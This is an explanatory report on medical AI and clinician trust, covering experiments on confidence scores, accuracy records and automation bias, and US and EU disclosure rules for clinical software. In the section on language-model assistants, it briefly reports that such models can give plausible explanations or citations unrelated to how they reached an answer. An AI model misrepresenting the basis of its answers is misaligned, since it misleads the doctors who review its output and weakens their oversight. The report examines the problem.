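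Even a perfect check of whether sources support an answer would miss some wrong answers. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a source can be out of date, and a claim that it fully supports can then be wrong. In an exam, the source may instead be current and the official answer out of date. Chanda and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. With a label such as "supported by the 2019 guideline", the physician would know what the software had checked, and would still have to judge whether the guideline holds and fits her patient.

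## Whether clinicians can learn when to rely on an AI

A physician could follow an AI more selectively if she knew where it tends to fail. She could learn this from a general accuracy figure, from the AI's record on similar patients, from training, or from what happens to her own patients. Information about the case at hand has produced the best results so far, but the evidence for it is weaker than some supporters suggest.

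### An accuracy label or a record of similar cases

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue that clinical software should show how well it has done on past cases like the current one. Their argument relies on an experiment with 272 people, first reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). The participants were American adults recruited through the site Prolific, not a sample of clinicians. Their task was also not medical. They guessed whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours.

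Participants made 10 practice guesses and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether it was right. One group worked alone, while the others saw predictions from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Some of them also saw that the AI was 80% accurate overall, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people.

Behzad and colleagues grouped similar people by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict which of the AI's answers would be right. The tree sorts people by one feature after another into groups of similar people. The screen showed the AI's accuracy for the person's group, for example 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%.

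The last three columns of the table compare each group's odds of following the AI with those of people who saw only its predictions.

| What people saw | Correct answers | AI right | AI wrong and unsure | AI wrong and confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
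| Prediction and record on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall figure seems to have made people slightly more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, so it barely changed their scores. Suppose the sore-throat program is right for 95% of adults and 50% of children, and a third of the doctor's patients are children. A label of "80% accurate" would be true, but it would lead her to trust the program too little for adults and far too much for children. American and European rules on medical software call for accuracy information, but a single average would leave her with this problem.

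Only the groups that saw the AI's confidence or its record did significantly better than people without AI. The record helped no more than the confidence score. People who saw the record got one more answer in 40 right than people who saw only the prediction, a difference probably too small to rule out chance in groups of about 50 people.

Gurney and colleagues write that the record was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 results don't support this. Four of the AI's eight wrong predictions came with misleadingly high figures, and in those cases people who saw the record were more likely to follow the AI than people who saw no figure. The confidence score appeared to mislead people even more, but the difference between the score and the record was not significant. A record's main advantage in a clinic would be to expose errors the AI makes with high confidence.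 The experiment could not test this, because Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the confidence score and the record were always both above 80% or both below it.

A record of how often the AI was right for similar patients could, in principle, help clinicians learn when to rely on it, because the record comes from outcomes instead of the AI's own estimate. If the sore-throat program shows 90%, a note that it was right for 70% of similar patients would tell the clinician that 90% is too high. But the record is least reliable for unusual patients, because the hospital has seen few like them. If it has seen only ten and the AI was right for nine, the AI's true accuracy for such patients could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The hospital would also have to build the record from patients who were not in the AI's training data. Behzad and colleagues' AI was right for 90% of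 the people it had trained on but only 80% of new ones.

### Training physicians to be critical

General training in AI does not reliably protect physicians from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

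Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably even greater among those who read the bad advice.

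The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but not enough. It also had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the good advice that the second group did not get in three cases, rather than harm from the bad advice. Going without good advice can matter a great deal. In the Pakistani study that Managed Healthcare Executive described, physicians with a language model scored almost 29 points higher than those without one.

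A physician who has learned in a course that language models make mistakes still has to judge whether a particular answer is wrong. The same research group tested a more specific aid in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light color. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

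The traffic light is more likely to be the cause than the general accuracy figure, which helped Behzad and colleagues' participants so little, but Qazi and colleagues did not test the two aids separately. The benefit may also be smaller in practice, because other models can probably detect an error that a researcher planted in ChatGPT's answer more easily than one ChatGPT made itself. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

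### Asking physicians to judge each answer

A hospital could instead ask physicians to consider whether the AI is right. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested this with 20 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. The study used AI Monshin, software that questions patients on a tablet in the waiting room and gives the doctor a medical history with ten possible diagnoses. Each physician read 20 such histories, based on real patients, and had three minutes per history to suggest up to three diagnoses. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list.

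The extra question did not help. Physicians who answered it found the correct diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others, and the difference was not significant. Sakamoto and colleagues had planned the study to detect a gain of 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

The physicians judged the lists correctly 61.5% of the time. Guessing would have achieved 50%, because half of the lists contained the correct diagnosis. Physicians accepted 87 of 100 lists that contained the correct diagnosis and 64 of 100 that did not, so their main error was accepting bad lists.

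The physicians also had few clues about where the software failed. The ten good lists and the ten bad ones covered equal numbers of uncommon diseases and atypical presentations. The software had missed shingles and heart failure in patients with typical symptoms, so a rule such as "doubt the AI when the case is unusual" would not have worked. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians received no warning when they trusted the software too much. The software in the drone-simulator study that inspired the experiment did give such a warning.

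Physicians who judged the AI's list correctly found the diagnosis 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues treat good judgement of the AI as a contributor to accurate diagnosis, but accurate diagnosis could easily lead to good judgement of the AI instead. A physician who has already recognised appendicitis only has to check whether it is on the list to judge the list correctly.

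### Learning from patients' outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice that an AI is faulty when they see what happens to their patients. Its two experiments included a total of 223 physicians, recruited through Prolific. Each physician decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients "highly sensitive" to the drug and half "lowly sensitive". After each decision, the physician immediately saw whether the patient had recovered.

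The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | Effective drug, "lowly sensitive" | Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | Useless drug, "lowly sensitive" |
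|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 70 | 51 | 68 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

When the drug worked, physicians treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients with the unfavourable label, and about five fewer patients recovered as a result. How often physicians gave the drug did not depend significantly on how reliable they considered the AI or on their general attitude to AI.

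Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and probably assumed that someone had validated the AI. The treatment rates also include the first few patients, when the physicians had only the labels to go on. The ratings at the end are a better test of what the physicians had learned.

Even a physician who kept a perfect tally might not have been able to dismiss the labels in the first experiment. At the average treatment rates, she would have treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others. With so few patients, she could not have ruled out a true difference in recovery rates of up to about 28 percentage points. The physicians' ratings for the two groups differed by only about 19 points.

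Their belief in the useless drug is harder to excuse. The average physician in the second experiment treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and the two groups recovered at about the same rate. That was enough evidence to reject the ratings of 68 and 47. Physicians probably saw many treated patients recover and credited the drug, without comparing them with the untreated patients.

### Why feedback is weaker in practice

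Feedback in a clinic is usually slower and less complete than in these experiments. If the doctor acts on the program's 90% confidence and prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat, the patient will probably recover whether the cause was bacterial or viral. She may count the recovery as a success for the program even if the antibiotics were unnecessary. Many patients never return, or a colleague elsewhere makes the final diagnosis. The doctor is more likely to hear about patients who got worse without treatment, so the outcomes she sees are a biased sample.

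Mistakes concentrated in a small group of patients are especially hard to notice. Suppose an AI is right for 95% of a doctor's younger patients but only 70% of those over 80, who make up one in 20 of her patients. She uses it for 20 patients a day and eventually learns the true diagnosis for one in ten. She would then find out whether the AI was right about one patient over 80 every ten working days. After 20 such patients, she could expect to have seen six errors, compared with one from a system that was 95% accurate. That might be enough to make her suspicious, but it would take 200 working days, and the developer might have changed the software by then.

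Fifty doctors who pooled their cases could collect the same evidence in four working days, once the diagnoses were known. The strongest argument for a record of similar cases is that a hospital can gather outcomes that no individual doctor would see in time. But someone has to follow up the patients, including those who seemed to do well.

Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.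 Real systems make errors less often, so doctors would get even longer runs of good advice before the first error.

### What radiologists want to be told

For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about software for chest X-rays. All the radiologists had used such software daily for four years. They most wanted a heatmap, which marks suspicious areas on the image, and a confidence level for each finding. They also asked for the software's sensitivity and specificity, its known weaknesses and an easy way to report errors. One radiologist wanted to know "the range of what it's good and not good at". Many preferred to read the X-ray themselves before switching on the AI's output.

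Some of these requests have better experimental support than others. Confidence levels helped Behzad and colleagues' lay participants, but radiologists who saw CheXpert's probabilities did no better on average, because of how they combined those probabilities with their own. Overall sensitivity and specificity have the same weakness as the "80% accurate" label. If the developer reported them separately for each finding and type of patient, they would be closer to a record of similar cases, and clinicians could see what the software is good at.

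The evidence on explanations is mixed. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, researchers reported that features such as heatmaps and confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. But in 22, researchers found that some formats increased mental effort or led clinicians to rely on the AI too much. A heatmap can also look convincing when it marks the wrong place, and one of the AI experts in Thailand warned that a high confidence score does not guarantee the right location.

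Most people Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed thought that doctors more often trusted AI too little than too much. The experiments with planted errors seem to suggest the opposite, but they were designed to detect excessive trust. When half of the recommendations are wrong, physicians have far more chances to follow bad advice than they would with a good system in a hospital. With a good system, rejecting sound advice could be the more common mistake.

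The radiologists also said that they had learned the software's typical errors through use, and now checked findings of those kinds more carefully. Their examples included nipple shadows and heart monitor leads, which the software mistook for disease. A radiologist can recognise such an error from the image, without waiting to hear what happened to the patient. She can't learn this way about a tumour that she and the software both missed, because their agreement looks like a success. A button for reporting errors wouldn't record these missed tumours either, unless the hospital also checked later scans and biopsies.

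## United States rules on what medical software must disclose

Clinicians usually depend on a program's developer to tell them where it tends to fail. In the United States, two federal agencies set most of the rules on what developers must disclose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health record systems and the predictive tools supplied with them. Neither has a general rule requiring developers to show how confident a program is about an individual patient. ONC requires a list of facts about each predictive tool, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

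### Software that escapes device regulation

In December 2016, Congress removed some kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act deals with decision support for clinicians. Software escapes device regulation under this section only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
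2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

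CheXpert would fail the first condition because it reads X-rays. The sore-throat program, which uses only the findings the doctor enters, could meet all four.

The fourth condition works as an indirect disclosure rule. If a developer tells clinicians too little, its software counts as a device, and the developer may need FDA clearance before selling it. The omission alone does not break the law. The section does not mention accuracy, known limits or confidence.

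The condition also assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will not rely on it too heavily. Chanda and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt this, because physicians who had read CORA's sources still usually abandoned a correct answer when a passage seemed to support an incorrect one.

### What the FDA asks exempt software to disclose

The FDA explains how it reads the four conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document whose current version dates from 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may meet the fourth condition in another way. The FDA recommends that the developer do the following:

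- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- list the information the software needs and how good that information must be
- describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies, including any groups of patients in which its performance is untested or varies widely
- show, with each recommendation, the relevant facts about the patient and any "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data

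Only the last item concerns uncertainty about an individual patient. In one FDA example, a program suggests follow-up for people with COPD based on their age and how far they walk each day. It shows the doctor how many days of step counts are missing and whether the counts vary a lot, so she can give its suggestions less weight when the data are poor.

These are reasons for doubt, but the doctor still has to judge how much doubt they justify. The FDA does not ask developers of exempt software to display a probability, publish calibration results, or make the software abstain when it is too uncertain. A program could report every missing measurement and still show 90% confidence in diagnoses that are right 70% of the time.

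A developer cannot meet the fourth condition with general claims about its data. In another of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developer says it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. The FDA would treat the software as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose what information the software uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

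Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, no matter how much its developer discloses. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. It says this can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software didn't prompt them.

### The changes of January 2026

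The FDA issued its first final guidance on the exemption in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the guidance added conditions with no basis in the statute and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with minor corrections. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA did not ask for public comment before replacing it, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI.

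The main change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results may show just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The FDA still thinks that such software fails the third condition, because it directs clinicians to a specific diagnosis or treatment instead of giving them options.

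A program's high confidence means the alternatives are improbable only if the program is well calibrated. Suppose it shows a single diagnosis whenever its confidence is above 98%, but is right in only 80% of those cases. One in five of those patients has something else, and the doctor sees no alternative on the screen. The developer may believe that its software qualifies for the FDA's leniency, and the guidance does not call for the calibration results that would show otherwise.

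The change may also make some software more honest. If developers can avoid device regulation only by offering several options, they have a reason to list diagnoses they consider implausible, which makes the diagnosis seem more uncertain than they think it is.

The FDA also moved its test for urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, as Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA webinar. The FDA's new leniency excuses only a failure of the third condition, so it does not cover software for urgent decisions. For example, the FDA will leave alone a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as blood pressure and smoking, but it will regulate the same program if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

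On 7 January, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin reported in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). But the decision support guidance of 29 January still lists that document among existing policies and links to a copy held by an international forum of regulators. Developers therefore have conflicting guidance on how thoroughly to validate their software.

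### Software that the FDA regulates as a device

The FDA's main guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is still a draft. The agency published it in January 2025 and, in October 2026, made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Until the guidance is final, developers have to follow general device law, which requires labelling with adequate directions for use, and provide whatever the FDA asks for when it reviews their product.

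*FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the 67-page draft, which covers a device's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. The FDA recommends labelling that explains the model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limits in terms users can understand. It suggests a "model card", a short standard summary, as one way to do this. The FDA also says developers should test whether users understand the information they need to operate the device safely.

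The draft calls for performance results in relevant subgroups as well as overall. Subgroup results could reveal a system whose stated risks are accurate on average but far too low for older patients. Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, lists validation across representative populations among the draft's main expectations, along with monitoring for changes in performance after sale.

The draft addresses uncertainty partly through confidence intervals around the performance figures. Suppose a device detects 85% of tumours, with a confidence interval of 80% to 90%. The interval shows how precisely the developer has measured the average detection rate, but it does not help a radiologist judge whether the device has missed a tumour in the scan in front of her.

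In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly issued guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as the degree to which a developer clearly communicates appropriate information about a device to the people who need it. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. The regulators also recommend that developers disclose known limits, such as biases and gaps in the data, and design the display around what users need at each point in their work. The principles are voluntary and set no minimum level of accuracy or calibration.

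### The federal label for predictive tools

ONC's HTI-1 rule, issued in December 2023, was much more specific. It set disclosure requirements for predictive tools in certified record systems. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The rule defined a predictive tool as one that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. This definition did not depend on how risky the tool was, as DLA Piper notes in *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023), so it could include software that the FDA does not regulate.

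Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
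- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

The list also includes uses the tool is not suitable for, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Users must be able to read the information in plain language, on the screen or through a link. Developers must also apply risk management to these tools.

In December 2025, ONC proposed HTI-5, a rule to reduce its certification requirements. The proposal was to remove 34 of the 60 criteria and, in the words of ONC's summary, "fully remove" the requirements for what it called AI model cards. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as significantly scaled back. But the final rule still removes the AI label's 31 facts and the duty to manage risk.

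ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the official text of the final rule, takes effect 60 days after publication, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. Nonalgorithmic gives the date for the AI provisions as 28 December 2026. The label is therefore still required until then, although developers have little reason to improve one they can soon withdraw.

### Accuracy, limits and the individual case

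The table sorts the provisions by what they ask developers to disclose.

| Provision | Status in December 2026 | Accuracy of the system | Known limits | Confidence in the individual case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 520(o)(1)(E) | Law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Final, not binding | Results of clinical studies | Patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely | Missing or unexpected data, but no probability |
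| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft, not binding | Performance overall and in subgroups | Yes | No set requirement |
| Joint transparency principles | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | No set requirement |
| HTI-1 label | Binding on certified products until 28 December | Yes | Yes | No |

The rules mostly cover what a hospital needs to know when choosing a system. They offer much less to a clinician deciding whether to believe a particular result. An overall accuracy figure is a poor substitute for information about that result, since it barely changed people's decisions in Behzad and colleagues' experiment.

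### A sepsis alarm under these rules

The FDA's decision support guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device. Such an alarm fails the third condition because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. By this reading, the Epic Sepsis Model and COMPOSER are devices. But hospitals had used sepsis alarms for years before 2026, when the FDA cleared what CIDRAP called the first AI-based early warning system for sepsis, so a hospital should not assume that the FDA has reviewed the alarm it uses.

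HTI-1 also applies to Epic's model, because Epic supplies it with certified record software. Until 28 December, hospitals can see how Epic validated the model, how well it performs and what its limits are, which helps them decide whether to switch it on. But the same score means different things at different hospitals, so a nurse could not judge from a general performance figure how worrying a score is at hers. None of these provisions specifically requires Epic to show her the hospital's own record for that score.

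HTI-1 covers tools that developers of certified software supply, so it probably does not cover COMPOSER, because the university that uses COMPOSER also developed it. None of the provisions specifically requires a hospital to tell nurses when COMPOSER labels a patient "indeterminate". The FDA's recommendation to report missing or unexpected data would fit well here, but the FDA wrote it for exempt software, and a sepsis alarm is not exempt.

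### A language-model assistant under these rules

How the rules treat a language model depends on who supplies it and for what purpose. Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a patient's notes and lists possible diagnoses for a doctor. It uses text instead of images and offers several options, so it could meet the first three conditions for exemption if the decisions are not urgent.

The fourth is harder to meet. The FDA recommends that a doctor be able to see how the software applied its logic to the patient. A language model can give a plausible explanation or citation that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Wallat and colleagues found this with many citations. A doctor who checks such a citation may be reviewing a basis for the recommendation that the model did not use. The FDA does not say in its guidance whether that review is enough.

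If a doctor instead asks a general-purpose chatbot, the device rules probably do not apply, because the legal definition of a device depends on its developer's intended purpose. HTI-1 applies only in some settings, and language models probably count as predictive tools when developers of certified record software supply them to support decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*. The same model could therefore have a label in the hospital's record system but not in the doctor's web browser.

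The FDA is still working out its approach to medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. It published a discussion paper on them in August 2026. RAPS reports in *GenAI* that the FDA has received more than 500 comments and plans to draft guidance in fiscal 2027. The discussion paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Like the BODHI map of stakes and complexity, these two measures leave out how likely the output is to be wrong.

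### The case for lighter rules

ONC gave three reasons for removing the label, according to Nonalgorithmic: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC also expects that lower barriers will bring more competitors into the market, which would give hospitals more choice. The EHR Association, which represents makers of health record software, said the final rule included a number of its recommendations.

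The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. That figure covers the whole rule, including the removal of 14 criteria, many of which concern old technology, and does not separate out the saving from dropping the AI label.

Businesses make a similar case to the FDA. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. It says rules badly set "in either direction" could do this, so it does not argue that fewer rules are always better. If a tool would prevent deaths, a year's delay for paperwork means more patients die, but a tool with misleading confidence could also cause deaths if it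 arrived sooner.

### The case for keeping the label

A large majority of public commenters opposed removing the label. Some pointed out that its main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, so it mattered little whether clinicians opened it at the bedside. Nonalgorithmic adds that a hospital could use the label as a record of what the vendor had promised and compare those promises with how the tool performed.

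The first version of Epic's sepsis model did much worse in the Michigan team's test than Epic had reported, which shows why this comparison matters. A label with Epic's figures would have given every hospital a specific claim to test, though the label alone would not have revealed the problem.

ONC's argument that the FDA will look after safety is weakest for exempt software. The FDA does not review this software before sale, so it may never learn that a developer has disclosed too little. Nonalgorithmic writes that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum for these tools. This is slightly overstated, because to keep its exemption a developer must still let clinicians review the basis for the software's recommendations. But without the label, hospitals will have no standard list for checking what developers disclose.

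Nonalgorithmic also cites Medicare's trial of AI in deciding whether to approve treatments in advance. According to trial records, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, so clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. These figures come from monitoring of tools that make insurance decisions, so they are not direct evidence for labels on clinical software, but they do show how much an outside check can reveal about a tool in use.

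Hospitals can get some of the label's information themselves. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts, request them again whenever the developer updates the model, and monitor the tool's performance locally. A hospital could also ask for calibration results on its own patients, which would help clinicians interpret a displayed risk better than a national average would. A large hospital group may be able to insist on these terms, but a small practice may have to accept whatever the developer offers.

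## The EU AI Act and European medical device law

In the European Union, two laws require developers to state how accurate a medical AI system is. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI, but these will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. A reform now before the European Parliament could remove most of them before then. Neither law expressly requires a system to show how sure it is about an individual patient.

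### How a medical AI system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The MDR is on the list, and it covers software intended for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction and treatment. It sorts devices into four classes, from I (low risk) to III (high risk). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains that the class determines whether the manufacturer must involve a "notified body", an independent organisation that checks devices. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, so its manufacturer must involve a notified body.

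The sore-throat program would therefore be high-risk in Europe, although it might fall outside device regulation in the United States. A sepsis alarm would probably be in a higher device class, because a mistake could kill a patient, but the AI Act would impose the same requirements.

A general-purpose chatbot is not a medical device if its developer does not intend it for medical use, even if doctors consult it every day. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that only high-risk systems have a direct legal duty of accuracy, so this chatbot would have none. But a developer can't avoid the duty just by adding a disclaimer. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on its promotional material, so a company that advertised its chatbot to doctors as a diagnostic aid would have trouble denying a medical purpose.

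### Article 13 and the instructions for use

Under the Act, the company that supplies a system is the provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. Most of the duties in Articles 13 to 15 fall on the provider. Article 26 sets the hospital's main duties, which are to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs.

Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the current text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the instructions must include:

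- the level of accuracy the hospital can expect, and how the provider measured it
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or endanger patients
- "when appropriate", performance for specific groups of people
- "where applicable", information that helps the hospital interpret the output

A provider that had tested its program only on adults would have to disclose this if children might foreseeably be among the patients. The last item would help with a score like Epic's, which runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage. The provider would struggle to argue that explaining the score was not applicable.

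The deployer is the hospital, not the nurse who uses the system, so a provider could satisfy much of Article 13 with a manual that the hospital's purchasing department reads and the nurse never sees. The hospital would then have to tell the nurse what she needs to know.

### Article 14 and human oversight

Article 14 deals with the people who oversee the system. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the hospital to take. "As appropriate and proportionate", these must enable the people in charge to do five things:

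1. understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use it, or disregard its output, "in any particular situation"
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The hospital has to choose people with the competence, training and authority to do this. Ordering doctors to follow the AI in every case would defeat the fourth aim, and giving them no time to consider the AI's output would nearly defeat it, even if the hospital's written policy allowed them to disagree.

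The duty on automation bias is weaker because it concerns awareness rather than behaviour. Even physicians trained in using AI did much worse when some of its recommendations contained errors. Article 14 also mentions only excessive reliance, but the radiologists who saw CheXpert's probabilities tended to give them too little weight. A provider that dealt only with automation bias would not correct that.

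### Article 15 and declared accuracy

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life but sets no minimum figure. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions, and must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people.

The provider has considerable freedom in choosing the metrics, and nothing in Article 15 expressly prevents it from declaring only an AUROC. The heart-risk models QRISK2 and NICE Framingham have almost identical AUROCs, even though NICE Framingham overestimated risk.

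A single figure also can't describe a system that performs differently at each hospital, as the second version of Epic's sepsis model did. A European provider of such a system could declare a range, but each hospital would still have to measure where its own results fell within that range. The hospital's duty to monitor the system gives it a reason to do so.

### Limits of accuracy in device law

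The MDR has a similar rule that already applies. Under section 15 of Annex I, diagnostic devices and devices with a measuring function must be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and the manufacturer must state the limits of their accuracy. The instructions for a device with a measuring function must also give the degree of accuracy claimed for it.

It is doubtful that an AI's probability counts as a measurement. European guidance on classifying devices describes a measuring function as the quantitative measurement of, for example, a physiological or anatomical parameter, with the result given in legal units or compared with a reference in such units. Software that measures a tumour's width in millimetres fits. A 90% probability of infection does not fit well, because it describes how strongly the evidence supports a diagnosis. The patient either has the infection or doesn't,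 so no instrument could show that the true value was 84% instead.

The answer matters less for diagnostic software, because section 15 covers diagnostic devices whether or not they measure anything. It is less clear what "limits of accuracy" means for them. If a thermometer is accurate to within 0.1 °C, the user can apply that limit to each reading. But suppose the sore-throat program's manual states that it detects 90% of infections and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If half the patients in a practice have the infection, 90% of those flagged will have it. If one in ten has it, the program will flag 90 infected patients and 90 others out of every 1,000, so only half of those flagged will have it. The manual is correct in both practices, but a doctor can't tell from it alone how likely her own patient is to be infected.

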